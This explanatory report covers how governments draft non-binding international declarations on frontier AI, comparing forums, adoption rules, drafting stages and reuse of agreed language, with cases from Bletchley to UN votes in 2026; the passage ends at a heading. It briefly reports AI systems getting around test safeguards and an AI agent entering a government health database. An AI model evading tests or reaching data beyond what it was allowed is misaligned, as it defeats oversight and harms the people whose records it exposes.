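# How states with divergent interests draft international declarations on frontier AI

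## International AI declarations and the states that negotiate them

An international declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which states set out shared views or intentions without creating legal obligations. Governments have issued several since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Much of this diplomacy concerns who tests, who can use and who makes the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the UN General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University.

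### Declarations, treaties and UN resolutions

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it at home, and a state that breaks one violates international law. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty. A UN resolution is a decision that a UN body makes under its own rules of procedure. General Assembly resolutions mostly make recommendations to governments, but the Assembly can also use them to create bodies and forums within the UN. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the Assembly used a resolution in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

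A host government can produce an international declaration simply by inviting whom it likes, circulating a draft and publishing a list of signatories. Companies and campaign groups sometimes sign too. But Natorski (2025) concludes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation of soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

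No court will enforce a declaration, but governments still fight over single words in it, partly because wording that a state accepts once tends to reappear in later texts. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, the signatories credited five earlier efforts with laying the groundwork. One of them, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was only seven weeks old. The French presidency's copy of the declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists "verification" among the agreed priorities, while the Canadian copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), leaves it out. A government that fears foreign inspectors in its data centres would care which copy later drafters quote.

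Non-binding wording can also become law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, defined "AI system" in a recommendation, and the negotiators of the Council of Europe convention then adopted that definition almost word for word.

Governments also have to justify their positions to audiences at home. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration attacked international efforts that favour "burdensome regulations", as CSIS quotes it, so an American delegate who accepted regulatory wording abroad would be contradicting published policy. Leaders who sign have to defend that decision. According to the Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote on Facebook that his country had joined the Call for Control because AI's risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation.

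Reputation is also a factor, because signature lists are public and readers can see which states are missing. When the Call for Control came out, the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique put France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

### The parts of a text

Most declarations have a preamble, operative paragraphs and a list of endorsers. The Call for Control, which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister initiated, has all three on one page.

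Drafters use the preamble to record a shared diagnosis. In this one, the leaders begin with AI's potential, then turn to "serious risks to safety and security", mention recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards, and end with the principle that AI must stay under human control. A preamble does not oblige anyone to act. Drafters can also use it to record a concern that they cannot or will not turn into a request. Here that concern is the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which the leaders promise not to widen. The operative part offers poorer countries something narrower, namely access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

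The operative paragraphs contain what the signatories want done, and by whom. There are three:

1. Companies should adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate" common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

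The verbs get weaker as the requests get closer to what states themselves control. "Mandatory" is an odd word to use in a request to companies, since only a government can make a test mandatory, and the paragraph for governments does not ask them to do so. "Explore" does not commit anyone to a result. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not found an agency or specify the thresholds.

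The text ends with a list of 22 endorsers from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. A final line keeps the list open to leaders of other countries.

### Consensus, unanimity, vote and endorsement

Participants adopt a text by consensus, without a vote, when none of them formally objects, even if some do not support it. The General Assembly passed its August 2025 resolution this way. CSIS reports that within a month, the United States publicly opposed any multilateral governance of AI, including the new Dialogue.

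Unanimity is stricter because every participant must explicitly agree. NATO admits a new member only when all existing members agree, so Sweden had to wait for Hungary to ratify its accession in 2024.

In a majority vote, the larger side adopts the text and the losing side's opposition is recorded. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, over American and EU objections.

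A state endorses a declaration by choosing to add its name, whether or not others do. The Call for Control had 20 endorsing countries at its launch and 21 a day later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Attending a meeting does not amount to endorsement. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting of November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of the three countries is among the six that signed that day.

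### What the participants want

Governments bring both security and economic interests to these talks. Security interests concern harm from cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and a rival's military gain. Economic interests concern markets, chips, computing power and who earns the money. Delegates often argue for an economic interest in security terms, or the reverse, so it helps to distinguish the two.

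**The United States** wants to keep its lead and prevent international bodies from hindering it. At the Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later, in remarks quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump told the UN that same month that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

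The economic aim is for the world to use American technology and standards, which CSIS finds in an executive order of July 2025. On security, Washington has turned to smaller groups. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), they also called economic security fundamental to national security, so the signatories deliberately made their economic and security interests hard to separate.

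The American position has moved more than any other. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, led a General Assembly resolution in 2024, and then declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. There are signs of a second, narrower turn. In September 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". By November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking about ways for the United States and China to warn each other of safety problems and share testing methods, VOA reports, citing Reuters. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, also lists the United States among the endorsers of the February 2026 declaration. The United States therefore still signs some declarations, but those it has signed since 2025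 are either its own or, like New Delhi's, built on voluntary measures.

**China** wants AI rules to be made at the UN, and it wants access to technology that American export controls deny it. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in 2025 that he opposed "artificially imposed technological barriers", and China warned against governance by "the club of wealthy nations". These complaints are largely economic. CNews reports that in September 2026 China's ambassador Fu Cong called for limits and close cooperation on security, and accused certain major powers of seeking monopoly and digital hegemony. China's third concern is sovereignty, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asked AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to.

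CSIS finds that this position has been broadly consistent over the years and sees it partly as a way to weaken American leadership. Beijing kept to it in October 2026 with a "Xiong'an Vision" that favoured UN-centred regulation and open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. China was nonetheless missing from the Call for Control at its launch, although the leaders behind it had asked UN members to consider the sort of institution Beijing says it favours. A role for the UN is apparently not enough by itself to bring China in.

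**The European Union** already has binding law in its AI Act, so it presumably gains when other countries adopt similar tests and standards. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for Control. Among member states, Germany signed at launch and France did not, yet France used its Security Council presidency that same week to hold a meeting on frontier AI risk. It argued there that AI creates a security problem by giving more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Europe's economic worry is dependence. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared computing power to emergency stocks of essentials and said a country should know where it comes from, who controls it and what happens if access ends.

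The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit, but neither it nor the United States signed the Paris statement of 2025. In the same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other governments and plans to put AI high on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also makes an economic and medical case for AI, citing treatments for cancer and dementia.

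**Middle powers**, several of which run their own safety institutes, can either adopt foreign frontier systems and depend on whoever controls them, or hold back and risk falling behind economically and militarily, according to a memo that Uppsala University (2026) presents. The memo's solution is for them to pool computing power, talent and data. Asking for shared evaluation and incident reports requires fewer resources and gives a country some knowledge of models it does not build. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued in November 2026 for more exchange on risk assessment, but added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Australia's security interest is no longer hypothetical after its prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

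Developing states mostly call for access to AI and representation in its governance. Iraq, speaking in 2025 for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked the Global Dialogue to address disparities in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. Mills supports the complaint about representation with a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. Many of these governments also want states to shape the UN's scientific panel, while Western governments prefer independent experts. Security is less prominent in their demands, though Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control.

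A state's bloc poorly predicts whether it will sign a given declaration. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call for Control, which the United States did not sign, and the United States' own San Francisco Declaration. India signed the San Francisco Declaration and nine days later voted with China and Brazil for the Russian draft at the UN, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

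### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

The number of endorsers can change because many of these texts stay open after the signing ceremony. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's IT minister first counted 86 countries and two organisations for the New Delhi declaration. Three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The figure for the Call for Control dates from the day after its launch, and the figure for the Paris Call dates from the day of signing. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the United States and 16 other countries backed the Kyoto Vision, an American initiative on AI in science. Resolutions that pass by consensus have no list of endorsers. The Russian draft had cleared only the committee by the end of November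 2026, and a plenary decision was due in December.

| Text | Date | Forum | Adoption rule | Endorsers | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, UK | Consensus of attendees | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes |
| US-led resolution on trustworthy AI | Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly | Consensus | No list | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, leaders | Consensus of attendees | 10 countries, EU | Yes | No |
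| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, ministers | Endorsement | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No |
| China-led resolution on capacity-building | Jul 2024 | UN General Assembly | Consensus | No list | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, France | Endorsement | About 60 | No | Yes |
| Resolution on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Aug 2025 | UN General Assembly | Consensus | No list | No objection | No objection |
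| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Endorsement | 89 countries, 2 organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Sep 2026 | Leaders' joint call | Endorsement | 21 countries, European Commission | No | No |
| Kyoto Vision | Oct 2026 | US-led initiative | Endorsement | 17 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nov 2026 | Leaders' meeting, France | Endorsement | 6 countries | No | No |
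| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | Pax Silica, US-led | Endorsement | 10 countries | Yes | No |
| Russian draft resolution | Nov 2026 | UN Second Committee | Majority vote | 79 for, 57 against | No | Yes |

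## Choosing the forum and the rule of adoption

Before drafting a declaration, a government has to decide where states will negotiate it and what will count as agreement. These choices determine who can block the text. They matter less for the preamble. Natorski finds that texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7, NATO and others all present AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a mix of opportunity and risk, so a drafter can get that diagnosis adopted almost anywhere. States mostly fight over the requests in the operative part, where the power to block matters a lot.

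### Four places to take a draft

In the UN General Assembly, any member state can submit a draft resolution. For sensitive subjects, the Assembly's president often appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to take charge of the draft and revise it. IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026) describes a recent example outside AI, involving two resolutions on UN economic and development bodies. The co-facilitators twice put the drafts through a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Both times, delegations objected to paragraphs in one of the drafts. The co-facilitators revised that draft further, and the Assembly adopted both resolutions in July 2026.

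The UN General Assembly prefers consensus but can always vote, and on most subjects a simple majority of the states voting yes or no is enough, so no single state can block a resolution. A state that dislikes one can request a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes how each country voted, and vote no. It loses little by doing so, since it keeps its seat and can still take part in whatever the resolution sets up. But its vote prevents the sponsors from claiming to speak for all 193 members, which they work hard to be able to do. The American resolution of March 2024 had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

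A summit host has more control because it chooses the guests, the first draft and the rule of adoption. Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley in 2023, but it sought the agreement of every attending state, which in effect gave each one a veto. The hosts at Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 asked for endorsements instead, a rule under which only the host can stop the text. A country whose endorsement the host badly wants can still get wording changed by threatening to withhold it.

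A country that refuses to endorse the declaration at such a summit gets some bad press, and the host loses an endorser. The declaration represents only the countries that endorse it. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement but a year later endorsed New Delhi's voluntary measures. This fits the suspicion that hosts soften the wording to win endorsements from major countries, but it is weak evidence because the two summits differed in many other ways.

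The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, has no voting procedure. The country holding the annual presidency circulates a draft, and the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate it. Any member can block a joint text. If one does, the other six lose the statement or have to publish something without the G7's name. The refuser may lose very little, especially if it is the member the others most need.

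A drafter might accept such terms because only seven governments have to agree, and one of them is the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. In October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. But the G7 cannot claim to represent anyone outside the group, a weakness China points to when it complains about governance by wealthy nations.

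A few governments can also write a text and then look for others that already share their views, which is how the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration both began. Outsiders cannot block such a text, so the initiators can ask for more, as the Call for Control does with mandatory testing. A country that declines to sign loses almost nothing, because few people expected it to. But without the United States and China, the call for mandatory testing lacks the support of the two governments that could impose it on most frontier developers.

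### How a possible vote changes the bargaining

Suppose that the sponsors of a text value it at 100 if it passes by consensus, 70 if the same text passes by a vote, and 0 if nothing passes. One state objects. If the forum can adopt texts only by consensus, that state can demand changes that reduce the text's value to the sponsors by up to 100, because they prefer even a badly weakened text to none. If the sponsors can call a vote and are sure of winning it, they will accept a reduction of at most 30 to keep consensus, since a larger one would leave them worse off than passing the original text by a vote. The objector can still deny them consensus, but it can no longer block the text.

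How much less a majority text is worth than a consensus text depends on who objects. If the objector is a small state without AI companies, the two are worth nearly the same. If the text asks frontier developers to change their conduct and the United States votes no, the majority text may be worth very little. The United States then has almost as much leverage in the Assembly as it would with a formal veto.

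The UN's resolutions on military AI show that a majority vote can sometimes achieve little. In 2024 the First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a text on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported that resolution but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

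The United States also opposed a resolution on the dangers of building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons, but the Assembly adopted it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The majority can put its alarm on record this way, but it has no say over how the United States runs its nuclear forces.

Sponsors who can count on a majority have less reason to make concessions, and less still when votes are routine, because a recorded vote is then less embarrassing. In a statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS, the EU once regretted the call for a vote on a science and technology resolution in the Second Committee, where it called striving for consensus a "tradition". That tradition now looks weak, since the committee voted on nine of the 12 drafts in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft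 resolutions on development* (2026), and on 12 of another 13 a day later.

A vote that a state loses almost alone is quite different from one that splits the membership. In late November 2026 the committee approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3. The United States had objected to its mention of meetings held in Tehran, so the tally does not suggest a dispute about the storms themselves. On AI, the Assembly has held one vote in which the objector was isolated, and its Second Committee has held another in which many states sided with the objectors.

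### February 2026: the members of the scientific panel

When the Assembly created the scientific panel by consensus in August 2025, the EU said that the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, the Secretary-General recommended 40 experts for three-year terms, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 members recorded no vote.

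The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

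Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance. The EU, joined by Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and others, welcomed the panel and asked its experts to protect their scientific independence. Britain urged the experts to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue".

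Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, not because of the American argument. Its delegate supported the panel but cited the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject just one. Mexico praised the list's balance and regretted that the United States had put the entire list to a vote.

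US opposition did not change the outcome, and all 40 experts took up their terms. The United States presumably expected this and wanted its opposition on record. The majority lost unanimity but got a working panel, which can write reports without US consent. The lack of American goodwill may hinder the panel later, since American companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models.

### November 2026: the Russian draft

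On 24 November Russia submitted a 13-paragraph draft to the Second Committee. Its title expressed support for the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to 72news.ru, and its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The list was much shorter than that of the 2024 American text, which had 123 co-sponsors, and was unlikely to reassure Western delegations.

The draft asked governments to review the two bodies' first year and confirm their support, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also affirmed the UN's central coordinating role and stressed technology transfer and digital sovereignty. It opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and left out military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Both outlets are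 Russian and rely on Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov.

By Chumakov's account in RAPSI, other states had accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia removed the most problematic provisions and added proposals from regional groups, while keeping the text focused on development. These concessions did not produce consensus. Russia may well have judged that it had enough votes without making more of them.

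The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Chumakov counted 42 abstentions. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47, but it gives the same number for a trade resolution from the same batch, so it may have copied one figure for both. The discrepancy does not affect the result.

EconoTimes also summarises the explanations that delegations gave:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, probably a reference to open source.
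- Ireland, for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive talks had taken place there.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Britain said that the vote itself showed the lack of consensus.
- Russia denied that the text duplicated other processes.
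- Cuba said that developing countries needed a real role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules.
- Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies.
- Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured resources for taking part in the second Global Dialogue.

Ireland was probably thinking of the review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The review is planned for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and states may use it to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. If a Russian-drafted text took a position on both bodies a year before the review, one side could quote its wording there.

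Chumakov told Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to put off decisions, above all on technology sharing and development aid. He may be partly right, since most declarations offer little on either. But Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland had all welcomed the panel in February, and in November they voted against a text that offered it support. They must have objected to the wording, the procedure or the sponsor rather than to the panel itself.

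A text from a neutral author can win far more support in the same committee. In November 2025 the committee's vice-chair submitted a resolution on information technology for development, which passed by 174 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). The comparison is loose because the subject was less contentious. But 57 votes against is a lot by the Assembly's recent standards. In each of five recorded votes from April and May 2026 listed by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), at most eight states voted no.

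Chumakov said that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, but by his own count 79 of the 178 delegations taking part, or 44 per cent, voted for the Russian text. Its supporters include China, India and Brazil, so they represent a large share of the world's population, but they do not include the United States. They also cannot resolve Zambia's complaint, because the 2025 resolution leaves travel support for poorer countries to voluntary contributions, and several rich countries that could pay voted against the Russian text.

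A committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly. No report of a plenary decision had appeared by 3 December. All UN members sit on the committee, so the plenary usually reaches the same result, but its decision can be delayed. In December 2025, a procedural dispute over one amendment led the Assembly to postpone many of another committee's drafts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

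### Matching the forum to the purpose

- To create a UN body, or change what one does, go to the General Assembly. Neutral co-facilitators and co-sponsors from several blocs improve the chance of consensus.
- A summit with open endorsement is a good choice for getting the United States and China onto the same list, as New Delhi did. Expect to pay in voluntary wording.
- If the aim is joint action by a few governments with influence over frontier developers, use a small club, but only after checking privately that no member means to block.
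- A like-minded coalition suits a demanding text that the major powers will not accept yet. Its authors should keep the list open and include commitments that the signatories can carry out themselves. They can also use the text to prepare a later UN negotiation, as the Call for Control does when it asks UN members to explore a new institution.
- Push a text to a vote when it can work without the losing side's cooperation, as the scientific panel largely can. If it depends on the losers changing their own conduct, winning the vote will achieve little.

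## Building one text and settling its wording

Once states have a forum, someone has to draft a text for all the delegations to discuss, then revise it until enough of them accept it. Large negotiations go through roughly six stages, although a summit host in a hurry may skip some.

### From input papers to a final package

The organisers start by collecting input papers, in which governments, experts and campaigners set out what they want. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, spent over two years on this before negotiations on its AI convention began. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes how a preparatory committee produced a feasibility study in 2020, consulted more than 200 participants in 2021 and, that December, listed possible elements of a treaty.

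The chair, host or secretariat then writes the first complete text, known as the zero draft because no government has accepted any of it yet. Delegations reply with amendments. If the secretariat inserts them all, it ends up with a compilation text, in which square brackets surround any words that at least one delegation disputes. A bracketed clause might look like this:

> Governments [will] [should] [require] [encourage] developers to test frontier AI models [before deployment] [as appropriate].

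Delegates must choose between "will" and "should", between "require" and "encourage", and whether to keep each of the last two phrases. These four choices allow 16 versions of one sentence, and ten such sentences allow over a trillion texts. In practice, delegates settle one bracket at a time, and some bracket words they could accept so they can concede them later.

The chair resolves the bracketed text through a series of revised drafts, usually labelled Rev1, Rev2 and so on. The chair then presents the remaining compromises as a final package, often under a silence procedure, and asks delegations to accept all of it or none. A delegation that reopens a provision at this stage can expect others to do the same.

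Delegates also need instructions from home before they can accept wording, so a delegation without instructions can delay the talks. Hoxtell found that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the Council of Europe talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. The EU was still working on its own AI Act, and the Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it.

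### The drafts of the 2025 UN resolution

Spain and Costa Rica facilitated the General Assembly's talks on the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They took suggestions from outside groups in February 2025, then issued a zero draft and two revisions. According to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), in Rev1 the facilitators proposed an independent committee to help oversee the choice of panel members, and a Dialogue fully open to companies, academics and campaigners. In Rev2 they instead gave states more control over appointments and cut outside participation to a single plenary segment. They also limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

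Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, was losing its seat and predictably called Rev2 a "clear regression". Rev2 was closer to the position of the G77 and China, who wanted states to come first in AI governance, but it did not satisfy them either. In June they said they could not support the draft and asked for arrangements that put more weight on helping developing countries with AI policy and law.

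The Assembly adopted a text by consensus in August. The United Nations reported that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned others not to mistake this for giving up on capacity-building. Under the text, the Secretary-General recommends experts and the Assembly appoints them, which looks like a compromise between an independent committee and direct control by governments. This procedure also allowed the United States to vote against the appointments in February 2026.

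The non-military limit removed more content. Global Partners Digital warned that it could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Most frontier models are dual-use. The panel can study such a model, but it may have to leave out the uses that worry governments most.

### Who holds the draft

In a compilation text, which collects the wording each state proposes, deleting a phrase means persuading the state that proposed it to withdraw it in front of everyone else, so the text mostly grows. The alternative is a single negotiating text, a draft that a chair or facilitator holds and revises in response to criticism from all parties. A state can then give way without publicly withdrawing anything, because the chair makes the change.

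The best-known early case is the UN's third conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. After six weeks of deadlock at the 1975 session in Geneva, the delegates asked the chairmen of the three main committees to prepare a single text, as Lake recounts in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. Lake was not impressed, but observed that delegates could at least go home with a draft convention.

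The conference's president attached a note to each part, including the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text Part III* (1975). He described the text as a "procedural device" and said it did not represent an accepted compromise. Delegations kept their earlier proposals and could still submit new ones.

These assurances made the text easy to accept as a starting point, but the chairmen still gained a lot of power. They and the president merged the parts in 1977 under rules that the president explained in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977). Each chairman made the final decision on the wording of his own part. He could change it even without substantial agreement if the talks had made some progress and the change would help bring about general agreement later. Where delegations had not negotiated an issue, he had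 to leave the text as it was, except for changes required by edits elsewhere.

That last rule favours whatever the first draft contains. In 1975 one chairman named Jamaica as the seat of the new seabed authority because the Group of 77 wanted it there. Malta and Fiji later offered to host it too. The conference had not discussed the matter by 1977, so Jamaica stayed in the text, which also indicated that Malta and Fiji were interested. The International Seabed Authority is now based in Kingston, Jamaica.

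Whoever drafts the text can also shape a compromise before anyone has agreed to one. Delegations disagreed about whether seabed miners should pay the authority a fixed charge on production or a share of their profits. The same chairman included both in his text, added a mining fee and left out the figures. He said only that the text contained the elements of an eventual compromise. Delegations then argued about the amounts within his structure.

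This power had limits. At a 1958 sea conference, an expert commission's draft had the status of a basic proposal, which stood unless the required majority rejected it. The 1977 text had no such protection, so a chairman who strayed too far from what delegations would accept risked losing their support.

The other classic case is Camp David, where US President Jimmy Carter hosted Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel in September 1978. Within days the two leaders were no longer speaking to each other, and Carter worked out proposals with each in turn, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. The negotiation scholar Roger Fisher took part in the drafting and used a "one-text procedure", according to LitCharts' *Getting to Yes*, a study guide to his book. The mediator asks each side what is wrong with the draft, without asking whether they accept it, then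 rewrites it and asks again. He asks both sides for a yes or a no only when he can find no further improvement.

Criticising an American draft did Sadat and Begin much less political harm at home than accepting each other's proposals would have done. But Carter also had American aid to offer, which few chairs of AI talks can match. A single text makes it easier to find a deal that both sides prefer to no deal, but such a deal may not exist.

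### Bletchley and Seoul

The hosts of the 2023 and 2024 AI summits led the drafting of the declarations. They published the finished texts but not the drafts or amendments, so outsiders mostly cannot tell which government had which sentence changed.

The finished texts show how the hosts divided the material. At Bletchley, they covered safety testing partly in a separate statement by the chair of a leaders' session. That kept the details out of the declaration that 28 countries, including China, had to agree on. Six months later, ten countries and the EU, without China, took up that statement in an annex on safety science to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

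A host can keep a broad list of signatories on one document by moving the contentious part into a second, but countries that sign only the first have not accepted that part. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but readers cannot infer from this whether it accepts the approach to joint testing in the Seoul annex.

### Reusing agreed language

Negotiators also have smaller tools for settling wording. Susan Biniaz, a US State Department lawyer who worked on climate talks for decades, collected about thirty of them in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016). Some split the difference between two positions. Others sidestep the disagreement or change how the text looks, so that a government can defend it at home.

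The easiest way to settle wording is to reuse agreed language, which is wording from a text that the same states have already accepted. Officials at home have already cleared it, so a delegate can usually accept it without new instructions. In Seoul, the leaders called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, using the adjectives from the title of the UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024. They also cited that resolution and noted that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus.

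The drawback of reusing old wording is that it was written for earlier problems. A sentence from 2023 reflects what governments knew about AI then and how far they were willing to go. Each reuse also makes it harder to ask for more, because a state can reply that everyone was happy with the old sentence.

States can also reject language that was agreed only recently. The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Later that year, its Second Committee considered a draft on information technology for sustainable development, and the United States proposed restoring wording dropped from operative paragraph 34 by using "agreed language from paragraph 28 of the Global Digital Compact". The committee rejected the amendment by 107 votes to 57, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender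 Equality*. It had already rejected, by 100 votes to 66, an EU amendment to restore references to international law.

One likely reason states rejected words they had accepted a few months earlier is that they had accepted them as part of a long agreement that gave them other things in return. When a sponsor takes one sentence from that agreement, it asks the other states to accept the sentence again and get nothing for it. Russia went further and denied that the language was agreed at all. Its delegate said that the Compact and its parent agreement, the Pact for the Future, contained "non-consensus elements", especially on treating companies and other non-state actors as equal to states.

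The losing side then asked for separate votes on two paragraphs and lost both. After four votes, the committee approved the whole draft without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus. In a climate debate that day, Fiji's delegate complained that states were consistent about language only when it suited certain agendas. He was probably right. A drafter who wants to borrow a sentence should first find out what its supporters received in return for backing it.

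### Qualifiers

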